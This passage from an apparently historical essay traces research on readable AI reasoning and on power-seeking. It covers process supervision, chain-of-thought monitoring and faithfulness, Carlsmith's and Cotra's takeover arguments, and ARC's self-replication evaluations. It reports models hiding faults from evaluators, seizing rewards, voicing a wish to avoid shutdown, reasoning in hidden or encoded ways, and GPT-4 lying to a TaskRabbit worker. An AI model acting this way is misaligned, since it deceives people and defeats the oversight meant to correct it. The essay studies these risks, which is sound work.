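
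The training step hides some of the reasoning too. Once the model has learned to answer the heating question directly, it no longer writes out the costs. People can read how the team of copies worked, but not how the trained model reaches the same answer. Christiano and his colleagues tested the method on simple computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a program instead of a person to split them. They showed that a model could learn this way, but did not test whether people can split real questions well.

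### Supervising steps instead of results

Ought, an applied machine-learning laboratory, tried to make this kind of splitting practical. Its founder and president, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wanted machine learning to help with open-ended questions, such as whether to have a medical procedure. Engineers knew how to train a system only when they could clearly measure its success or easily judge its output, and they often couldn't do either for open-ended questions.

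In April 2022, Ought published *The spectrum*, better known as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Ought defined an outcome-based system as one that engineers optimise as a whole for its final results. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. Ought compared process-based design to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

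Ought's main example was a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help. The system first makes the question precise by specifying the kind of iron and the benefits the person hopes for, and then searches for papers. It checks whether each study's participants resembled the person, whether the study was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It drops every study that fails a test and summarises the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again.

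The model therefore does one small task at a time, and people can demonstrate or grade each one. Ought believed that the system could eventually choose the steps itself, since splitting a task into steps is also a task.

Ought placed WebGPT somewhere in between, because it learned how to search from whatever led to highly rated answers. The difference matters in a case that Nakano and colleagues had imagined, in which a model edits a Wikipedia article and then cites it. If the reward depends on the final answer, training makes such edits more common when they raise the reward. A person who grades the edit itself, without waiting to see whether it helps, should give it a low grade.

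Ought expected that process-based systems could work on questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as a vaccine's effects over decades. It also expected them to have what it called "safety by construction", because a system that never learns from an outcome measure is not rewarded for gaming it.

Karnofsky, who had started the argument about tools in 2012, also took up process-based supervision. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, he cited Ought's post but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. Since 2025 the idea has also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In MONA, the system does not learn from the distant consequences of its actions, but the person who approves each action is supposed to consider them.

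Ought built its ideas into Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing empirical studies. Its staff also made tools that recorded each step of a long piece of reasoning, such as working out whether a study had used a placebo, so that they could find the step that had gone wrong. Unlike most alignment proposals of the time, Ought's was part of a product that people used. But those users could look up the papers themselves, so Elicit did not test whether the method would work on a system more capable than its supervisors.

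### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, five months before Ought's post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) announced a less structured approach. It offered $1.2 million for examples of people writing down their thoughts as they made up a story. It planned to train a language model on these examples so that the model would write down its own thoughts.

The stories were text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens. In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy and hears a shout. In the dungeon master's notes, a student called Morven is attacking a zombie with fire, and the player's roommate recognises the voice but does not know about the zombie. The player sees only the roommate's reply that it sounded like Morven and he hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire. A reader can see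 from the notes why the roommate sounds worried about fire and does not mention zombies.

MIRI wanted about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, with an average of 250 words of thoughts per step. It estimated that this would come to 30 million words and take skilled authors 20 years of work in total. The model would then learn two tasks:

- to predict the next thought from the story so far, p(thought | story);
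- to predict the next piece of text from the story and that thought, p(text | story, thought).

The project would succeed if an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict what happened next, and if changing a thought changed the story in a controllable way. For instance, if somebody edited the thoughts so that the roommate knew about the zombie, the roommate ought to warn the player.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that relied on readable thoughts. But many people's plans did, and he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether current systems could work this way at all.

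A reader soon pointed out that each story would run to about 600 pages, while the models of the time could take in only about 2,048 tokens at once. Yudkowsky answered that authors find it easier to keep a long story going than to finish a short one, though MIRI would gladly pay for good short ones. Another reader made the more basic objection that the model might predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would not show how it wrote the story. MIRI's plan to edit the thoughts was meant to detect this problem but would not fix it.

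The first partial story that MIRI accepted had 266 steps and earned its team $5,320. By then, other research was already overtaking the project. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that a few worked examples in a prompt could get large models to write out a chain of thought, which also improved their answers. This method did not require the 30 million words of new text that the project sought.

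MIRI closed the project in May 2024. It had hoped to create a new kind of data set and to find someone who could build an organisation around it, but its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that it had achieved neither. The newsletter added that a data set worth having in 2022 was not necessarily still useful two years later.

### Externalised reasoning oversight

Tamera Lanham started from the chains of thought that models could already write. In "Externalized reasoning oversight", which she posted on 3 August 2022, she proposed making a language model think out loud and inspecting its reasoning before anyone acts on the result. Her plan had three conditions:

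- researchers can test whether written reasoning is authentic, which roughly means that reasoning they would disapprove of could not go unnoticed;
- they can build models that pass the tests and are still reasonably competitive;
- people or automated tools can oversee the reasoning.

Such a checker would be easy to add to the program in the library example. It would read "It is closed. Email Dana" before the program sent the email, and stop the program if the text mentioned, say, hiding something from Dana. Lanham thought the checker could be simpler than the model it checked.

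She had two early ideas for making a model depend on its written reasoning. One was to give it fewer layers, so that it could do less calculation internally and would need the text to work through a hard problem. The other was to have a second network predict the answer from the model's internal state while the model was still reasoning. Training would then penalise the model whenever the prediction was right, so that it would not reach an answer first and write the reasons afterwards.

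All of this was still a sketch, and although Lanham had drafted some tests of authenticity, she said they gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof even when combined. Ought's staff told her they strongly agreed with the direction. Ought's own approach was stricter because each step received only its own part of the problem, which made it harder for a step to rely on anything outside the text.

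### What the argument depends on

These proposals differ in who designs the reasoning and what people do with it, but the safety argument for all of them has the same four premises:

1. The system writes down the reasoning that matters.
2. What it writes is the real cause of what it does.
3. People, or tools they trust, can check the writing well enough to catch dangerous plans.
4. Competition will not push developers to abandon readable reasoning.

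#### Writing down the reasoning that matters

A commenter on Lanham's post argued that there is a "legibility penalty", because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. An experienced mechanic, for example, may recognise a fault by its sound but be unable to say how. A system that has to put everything into words will either do worse at such tasks or leave something out. The commenter thought this mattered less for mathematics and programming, where people can check a proof or program regardless of how its author came up with it.

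#### Writing down the real cause

People often decide first and find respectable reasons later, even when talking only to themselves. A reader asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham hoped her tests would catch this, and suggested that splitting the reasoning among separate model calls would leave less room for a long self-serving argument. Another reader doubted that the first of her conditions made the problem easier, because if researchers could tell in general whether a model's writing matched its internal workings, they would already have solved much of interpretability.

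Some researchers also worried that the words in a model's reasoning could drift from their usual meanings while still looking like ordinary English. If training rewards only correct conclusions, the model benefits from packing more information into its words than a person would. Penalising unusual language would not necessarily help, since it would only make the reasoning look normal. Lanham thought that training a model on people's approval of its reasoning carried a similar risk.

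Ought's separate steps partly protect against both problems because each step has so little context. A distilled model in Christiano's method lacks this protection once it answers directly.

#### Checking the writing

Even complete and honest reasoning might not mention the danger. One critic compared the problem to the way people drive animals to extinction, which is rarely deliberate and usually results from changing the animals' environment for some other purpose. An AI system might harm people in the same way without mentioning them in its reasoning, so the checker itself would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan.

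Lanham replied that she was trying to prevent one kind of failure, in which a model reasons its way to deception or seeking power. To catch side effects, she suggested having a variety of other models look for problems. The critic answered that asking AI systems which questions to ask is much like asking them what to do, which is safe only if they are already aligned.

The critic is right that reading a plan does not reveal everything wrong with it. The missing grant in the heating example is a harmless case of this. But an explicit plan to deceive somebody is one of the things safety researchers worry about most, and Lanham's method would be valuable even if it caught only that.

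#### Surviving competition

Ought itself raised the objection that developers can almost always improve a system's score on a given measure by training all its parts together for that score. The parts then stop having clear separate meanings. Ought's example was MuZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but it need not represent anything a person would recognise, because training optimised all the parts together to earn reward.

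The field's history was also discouraging, because researchers in computer vision and language processing had begun with structured systems and then replaced them with networks trained end to end. Ought hoped that good enough process-based systems would reduce the pressure to do this, and that laws might help, but it admitted that the pull towards outcome-based systems looked stronger.

One reader of Lanham's post was somewhat hopeful because mathematics and programming lend themselves to written reasoning, and progress in those fields alone might transform the economy. However, computers can also check final results most easily in those fields, and according to Kokotajlo, companies later used reinforcement learning there to reward models for completing tasks.

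OpenAI obtained better evidence for the premise in 2023. It trained one reward model to judge each step of a mathematical solution and another to judge only the final result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that the model trained on steps was much more reliable. OpenAI said it did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. If it did, developers would have a commercial reason to supervise reasoning.

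#### The concern about capability

Some people who accepted the premises still worried that the research might bring dangerous systems closer, because written reasoning makes models more useful. Soares thought it plausible that the Visible Thoughts Project would help models keep a long story consistent, and that the technique might spread. MIRI's policy in such cases was to work privately first. It tried this in mid-2021, but progress was too slow. It then went public, partly because others were publishing related results and the likely gains in capability were modest.

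Ought saw some benefit in making AI more capable. It argued that AI was already getting better at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and that somebody had to improve it at tasks like long-term policy, where feedback is slow.

Developers will drop readable reasoning if it makes systems worse, but if it makes them better, research on it speeds up AI. Supporters of these proposals have to accept the risk of speeding up AI, and MIRI's experience suggests that holding back would have achieved little. Google's researchers found chain of thought while looking for better performance, which was also the aim of ReAct's developers.

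### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's restatement

After programs like AutoGPT appeared, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most ambitious version of the argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which they entered in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They used "language agent" in its newer sense, and the agents they had in mind store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences.

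Safety researchers' main example was a simulated town called Smallville, built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written backstory and a growing list of observations, which a language model turns into a plan for the day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day asking people to vote for him. Anyone can read his plan to find out why he is talking to a neighbour.

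Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents avoid three problems of reinforcement learning:

- **Rewards that miss the point.** Researchers once tried to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down. A person can simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.
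- **Goals that generalise badly.** One system learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. In a place with many keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys it did not need. A language agent can understand that keys are only a means of opening chests.
- **Decisions that nobody can explain.** People can read a language agent's goals and plans, and other AI systems can search them for signs of power-seeking.

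Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then applied this to an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 divided the path from advanced AI to catastrophe into steps. The table shows his probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and their two ways of revising these probabilities.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
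| Misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This grows until humanity loses control | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Elsewhere in the essay, they say language agents should reduce the estimate by roughly a factor of ten, but their two calculations reduce it by factors of about 200 and five. They offer the numbers only as illustrations, and the spread shows how much the conclusion depends on what they mean by a "very substantial" reduction.

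The essay is convincing about communication, because a modern language model does understand what "put the red brick on the blue one" means. But a model can understand an instruction without being disposed to follow it, and the model inside the agent got its dispositions from training. If that training included rewards, the problem of faulty rewards remains, but in the model's training rather than the agent's.

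Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a version of this objection, in which a future model develops goals of its own and hides them in its plan for a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it could pursue a long plan only by storing notes in a memory that people can read. They also suggested having GPT-4 grade each plan for danger, or allowing an action only if ten copies of the model all recommended it.

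The claim that the model does not know it is controlling an agent has become much less plausible. Companies now train models specifically to work as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, so their training includes many examples of what their answers lead to. The suggestion about independent checks remains more plausible, although ten copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

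Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also responded to an experiment by Turpin and colleagues from the same year. When a prompt hinted at a particular answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that they had failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply does not account for agents that read web pages, which add other people's words to their own prompts. Some of those words will be advertising.

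A commenter under the essay raised questions that its argument left open. One was how much an agent would lose by having only written beliefs, since a person's beliefs are partly stored in the brain and never put into words. Another was whether, if the world changed and the model lacked a concept it needed, everyone would have to wait for people to invent the concept and write about it. The commenter also recalled that Christiano had worried about inputs that could make the underlying model in his own scheme misbehave, and that his proposed solutions were resource-intensive. There was no similar discussion for language agents.

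Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it might be safer to build no agents at all, but argued that if people were going to invest in agents anyway, they should choose language agents over systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers have since combined the two, which makes the essay's comparison less useful.

### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

In July 2023, Lanham, who had since joined Anthropic, posted a follow-up about measuring faithfulness, which is how well a model's written reasoning reflects what produces its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if a model writes that a train leaves at 9:00 and takes two hours, they can change "two" to "three" and ask for the arrival time. If the model still answers 11:00, it was not using that sentence to work out the answer.

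*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a paper from Anthropic, found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others. Replacing the reasoning with a row of full stops, which gave the model the same extra computation without any content, did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone could not explain why writing out the reasoning helped. The result is encouraging for Lanham's plan, though only for the models and tasks tested.

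By 2025, some researchers thought that people were trusting chains of thought too much. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommended against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation of a model's answer without further checks, such as changing the model's internal state and observing the effect. It still described written reasoning as useful for communication.

Training a model to reason faithfully may only make its reasoning look faithful. In *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning and found that a model could avoid the penalty even though its answers were often causally independent of its written reasoning, including when that reasoning was long and detailed. Lanham's readers had feared a similar result in 2022, that pressure on the text would improve it without changing the model's thinking.

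*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates two problems that earlier discussions often mixed together. In encoded reasoning, the text carries information that a reader cannot understand. In internalised reasoning, the model does some or all of its reasoning inside the network and leaves it out of the text. According to the paper, researchers had so far demonstrated internalised reasoning only in models heavily fine-tuned for the purpose, which shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is in ordinary products.

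The paper proposes three measures that start from the log-probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning and compare it with another case. In a simple measure of this kind, the other case is an altered version of the reasoning:

difference = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | altered reasoning)

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning. If altering an important step lowers this to 0.3, the difference in natural log probability is about 1.1, and the answer depended on the step. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the difference is about 0.02, and the model hardly used the step. A low value can be harmless. A model that already knows that seven times eight is 56 does not need to work it out, but its explanation of the multiplication can still be true.

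Written reasoning seems most trustworthy when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. Byrnes and Andreas both pointed out that a model can do only limited calculation for each word. A long plan with many dependent steps would exceed that limit, so some of the plan would have to appear in the text. This is encouraging, because the most dangerous plans are probably complicated. But the limit rises as models improve, and developers could remove it by letting models reason in numbers instead of words.

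Researchers are already working on such designs. *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden*, a forum post about the pressure towards unreadable reasoning, mentions a 40-page survey of the subject by 30 authors from 2025. It also notes that AI systems have a reason to keep using human language, because they have to work with people and with other kinds of AI.

Others have tried to make reasoning readable with less loss of performance. *Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning* proposes models that can stop calculating early when they don't need every layer, which saves computing power and pushes more of the reasoning into the text. Developers could turn the effect up for high-stakes tasks and down when performance matters more, though this leaves the choice to companies that are competing with one another. The proposal builds on Lanham's suggestion of shallower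 models without limiting every answer to what a small model can do.

Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations have jointly argued that reading models' reasoning is a promising but imperfect safeguard. They warned that it might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect an overseer's ability to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning.

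## From arguments about power-seeking to tests of autonomy

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted people to search agents' written plans for signs of power-seeking. This concern came from an older argument that almost any agent would pursue instrumental goals such as money and computing power. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers broke this argument into premises, applied it to the way companies trained language models, and began testing whether those models could gain resources on their own.

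### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He thought this danger differed from ordinary accidents because a capable agent that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread.

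He limited the argument to systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion;
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people and their surroundings.

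The Go program AlphaGo has the second property but not the third, strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. To have strategic awareness, a system would need to judge about as well as a person what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

GPT-3 was harder to classify. If a user asked it for an excellent business plan, it would write one, but Carlsmith did not count this as agentic planning unless the system chose its words to advance an objective. He thought such a model might plan internally while it wrote, and that its text alone was not enough to tell whether it did.

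Carlsmith also allowed that a group of systems could have a property that none of its members has. In his example of automating a chief executive's work, one system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits them into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings for the company, though none does so alone. The definition therefore covers language-model agents, although he published it eight months before WebGPT.

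### Why people would build such systems

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting people to build AI systems that plan was that such systems would be useful. Much valuable work, such as selling a product or running an experiment, involves choosing actions for their likely results. He also thought that the most efficient way to automate many different tasks might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Planning might also appear without anyone intending it, because a network trained to predict text might learn to plan in order to predict better.

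Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that much useful work would not require planning. Translation and protein classification did not seem to need it, and specialised systems might do most of the economy's work, as Drexler had argued. Carlsmith also thought people had a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. For example, people might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 managed with little.

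Companies have since built agents largely because customers want them, which supports his argument from usefulness. The support is stronger for the part about planning than for the part about strategic awareness, since a system can book a flight without modeling power in much detail.

### The chain of probabilities

Carlsmith's full chain has six premises. The last column multiplies his estimates as the chain goes on.

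| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
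| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini revised only the last four of these estimates, which is why their starting figure was about 10% rather than 5%.

The two estimates of 40% after the incentives premise lower the total most. Carlsmith expected that building a system that would never seek power in any situation would be very hard. But people need only a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems. He also saw a large gap between $1 trillion in damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) and the end of human control. A disaster might lead to recalls, new laws or bans, as nuclear accidents had led some countries to use less nuclear power.

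In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note did not give new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had reconsidered. Originally, his low and high estimates for each premise had produced results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What multiplying can hide

Yudkowsky called one problem with such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone who splits an event into enough stages, and hesitates to call any stage nearly certain, can make almost anything look improbable. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier stages have happened and to adjust their estimates of the later ones accordingly.

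An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a disaster requires three failures, and that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each failure independently has an 80% chance of happening in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. A forecaster who considers each failure separately gives it a 50% chance, and multiplies to get 12.5% for the disaster. The right answer is (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, or 26%, because the first failure is evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of the second from 50% to 68%.

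Carlsmith discussed this problem himself and replied that forecasting the conclusion directly has its own bias, since it hides how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he already had the six-premise version in mind. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so under his own assumptions the product is a lower bound on its probability.

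Other doubts lowered his estimate. The whole scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such predictions were usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also worried about AI, often because they worked on it.

The total therefore deserves little weight. The separate premises are more useful because two people with very different totals can use them to find which step they disagree about. Researchers could also start to examine some of the steps long before 2070.

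### Pretrained models rewarded for acting

Carlsmith's argument did not depend on any particular way of building AI. In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, tied it to methods that companies already used. Her report, *Without specific countermeasures*, follows an imaginary company called Magma as it trains a model called Alex to do all the work that a scientist can do at a computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and produces keystrokes. It learns in three stages:

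1. It predicts what comes next in text, video and other data.
2. It imitates what people do at a computer.
3. It earns rewards for its performance on many tasks, such as programming, games and business advice, with people judging much of the work.

OpenAI had taken GPT-3 through small versions of all three stages to make WebGPT. Cotra thought that a team with enough money, computing power and human labour could attempt Alex's training without learning to do anything fundamentally new.

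In the third stage, training pushes Alex towards the highest total reward over a task, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is at most 1 and can make later rewards count for less. People assign many of these rewards, and they make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alex writes a program with a fault. It gets a reward of 0.4 if it reports the fault. If it hides the fault, it gets 0.9 when the evaluator misses it and nothing when the evaluator finds it. Hiding the fault gives a higher average reward unless the evaluator finds at least about 56% of hidden faults. Magma can hire better evaluators, but if Alex can predict which faults they will find, it can report those and hide the rest.

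Cotra called this "playing the training game". To do it, a model needs situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is being trained and what its evaluators are like. GPT-3 had very little situational awareness. It could produce the statement that it was a language model from OpenAI, but could not consistently predict text about its own design. Cotra expected Alex to have much more, like a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

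Alex's situation changes when Magma lets many copies of it act through the internet. Their work soon becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow. Cotra argued that Alex can eventually get more reward by taking control of its rewards than by continuing to please people, and that pleasing people would also stop being its best option if it had come to want something else. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may only learn to wait for a better opportunity.

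She concluded that a takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions held: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only the obvious precautions. She adopted the first and third to see what would happen without special efforts, not because she believed them. People who quote her conclusion as a forecast leave out these conditions.

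The argument's weakest step is from the claim that training favours whatever earns the most reward to the claim that Alex deliberately works out how to earn it. A model can also earn high rewards through habits that worked in training, and those habits may not lead to a takeover outside training. Cotra answered that Magma would be training Alex to make creative plans in unfamiliar situations, and that habits would not be enough for this.

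*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) made a shorter version of the case and supported it with more experiments. Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI, had commented on Drexler's services three years earlier. The paper too assumed a large network that first learns to predict data and then learns by reinforcement on computer-based tasks. It drew this assumption partly from the methods behind ACT-1, Adept's browser agent, so by the end of 2022 a general paper about misaligned AI was using a language-model agent as one of its starting points.

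Ngo and his colleagues described three things a system might learn to do in training: exploit flaws in its reward without being noticed, represent goals internally, and seek power in pursuit of those goals. The evidence was strongest for simple versions of the first. In a 2017 experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. The system did this without any awareness that it was fooling people, and Ngo and his colleagues expected the problem to get worse once a system could tell which tricks its supervisors would miss.

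Safety researchers relied mainly on theory to study power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues had defined the power of a situation as the average value an agent could get from it across many possible goals. For example, an agent might choose between a corridor with three rooms and a corridor with one, and then pick a room. If its goal gives each of the four rooms a random value, the best room is in the first corridor three times out of four. For most goals, the agent therefore does better by keeping more options open. A switched-off agent has no options left, so for most goals it also does better by staying on.

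However, the result is about goals picked at random, whereas developers choose what to reward. A goal's scope also matters. Ngo and colleagues pointed out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee has a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives. Their argument needs goals that cover long periods and many situations. They thought developers would encourage such goals by training systems to do research or run organisations.

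They acknowledged that nobody had clearly demonstrated these properties in existing systems. In a later revision, they tested one small part of situational awareness by giving GPT-4 news articles and asking whether each could have been in its training data. GPT-4 classified every article correctly. It could use dates in the text, but it also picked up other clues, such as a person who had since changed jobs. A model that can do this might be able to tell training from real use, though the experiment did not test that directly.

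### Asking models what they want

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They wanted to test models for many tendencies, including the ones in these arguments. Writing thousands of questions by hand would have taken too long, so they had language models write them.

For a typical test, the researchers described a trait and asked a model to write statements that someone with the trait would agree with and statements that such a person would reject. A second model helped filter out statements that did not fit their labels. The researchers then asked the model under test whether it would say each statement, and counted how often its answer matched the trait. They made 154 sets of questions in this way or by more complicated procedures. Paid checkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the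 labels.

"Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" (2022) compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of training from human feedback. Larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and to keep their goals unchanged. More feedback training made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down and stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. These results were surprising because companies used feedback training to make models safer, and most people expected larger models to be better.

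A stated wish for resources is still weak evidence that a model would try to get them. Asked "Would you accept more computing power if it let you help more people?", an assistant trained to be helpful may say yes because that sounds helpful, and a model trained on a lot of science fiction may say yes because fictional computers do. Neither answer shows what the model would do with a credit card and an account at a data centre. On janus's view of language models as simulators, a new prompt may also bring in a character with different wishes.

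Perez and his colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. If a model's answers depend this much on who seems to be asking, they are poor evidence that it has a lasting goal. The test could also miss a model that did seek power, because a model that understood the test would have a reason to deny it.

A model's choices are better evidence of power-seeking than its statements. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models played text-based games about social situations. The models that researchers had fine-tuned to get the highest score took the most power-seeking actions. But a game may reward seizing power, and a model that learns to win it will not necessarily seek power elsewhere.

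*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) re-examined Carlsmith's premises in light of newer research. It added a version of situational awareness to his conditions, in which a system is aware that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. It concluded that the evidence was concerning but inconclusive. Many systems had gamed their objectives, but there was no public example of an AI system seeking power against its designers' wishes.

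### Testing whether a model could survive on its own

Researchers can measure what a model can do without knowing its goals. In 2022, Beth Barnes, one of the two people who had suggested WebGPT, began an evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became a separate organisation, METR. An early home page that METR has kept online lists Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers and mentions that the team was exploring safety standards. Such standards could make it harder for a company to proceed casually with a dangerous model.

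In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes argued that someone should check whether dangerous systems are safe before they are built, and certainly before they get internet access. Her project was an early attempt to provide the outside judge missing from Nakano and colleagues' principle about web access. Her *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* described ARC as a third-party evaluator working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

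The team concentrated on whether a model could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own. It would have to get money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and keep running. There were good reasons to treat this as a threshold:

- People can normally stop a misbehaving agent by switching off the model. A model that runs copies of itself on computers nobody has traced no longer depends on its developer.
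- Once that has happened, a safety test of the original model says little about what the copies may later learn to do.
- A model without the ability cannot take this route to power, whatever its goals, so the test avoids the problem of finding out what a model wants.
- The ability breaks down into ordinary tasks, such as setting up a server, on which a model visibly succeeds or fails.

The threshold does not cover every danger. A model could deceive voters, help somebody make a weapon or sabotage its developer's research without copying itself. It also might not need to steal computers if a company gives it thousands to use.

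### What ARC found with GPT-4

OpenAI published the first well-known results in March 2023 in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), which also covers Anthropic's model Claude, followed on 17 March.

According to the system card, ARC put GPT-4 into a simple agent loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a small amount of money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. It tested GPT-4 on parts of this task, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a freely available language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its activity. ARC's preliminary finding was that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources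 and avoiding shutdown in the real world.

In an episode that became famous, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

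ARC had no good tool for operating web pages, so a researcher carried out GPT-4's commands in a browser and described the results. Many reports said the model had hired and tricked a person by itself, even though it had this help. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie without being told to. It is not evidence that the model could have managed the whole task alone, and the system card's general finding was that it could not.

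That finding was limited because ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version had improvements relevant to the tests, such as a longer context. A model can also fail a test because its agent loop is badly designed, and anyone who later writes a better loop gets a more capable agent from the same model.

For this reason, evaluators began to want a safety margin between what a model can do in a test and what would be dangerous. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan (2024) talked with Barnes about these margins, called "capability buffers", and about whether models show their full abilities in tests.

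Some people worried that the tests might cause an accident, since they give a model practice at escaping. Christiano thought that if the testers were careful, this risk was much smaller than the risk of underestimating models and walking into danger.

Later in 2023, Barnes's team reported a more thorough study, in which they built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding information in a set of files to carrying out a complete phishing attack with a fake website. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

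### Agency as a matter of degree

ARC tested for a threshold, so a system just short of it would pass. In February 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues argued for paying attention to gradual change in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which covers language models as well as recommendation systems and other software already in use. The paper gives four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic. The table applies them to ChatGPT at its release and to the library agent from the beginning of this history.

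| Characteristic | What it means | ChatGPT in 2022 | Library agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so | Partly: it chose how to answer | Yes: nobody told it which pages to open |
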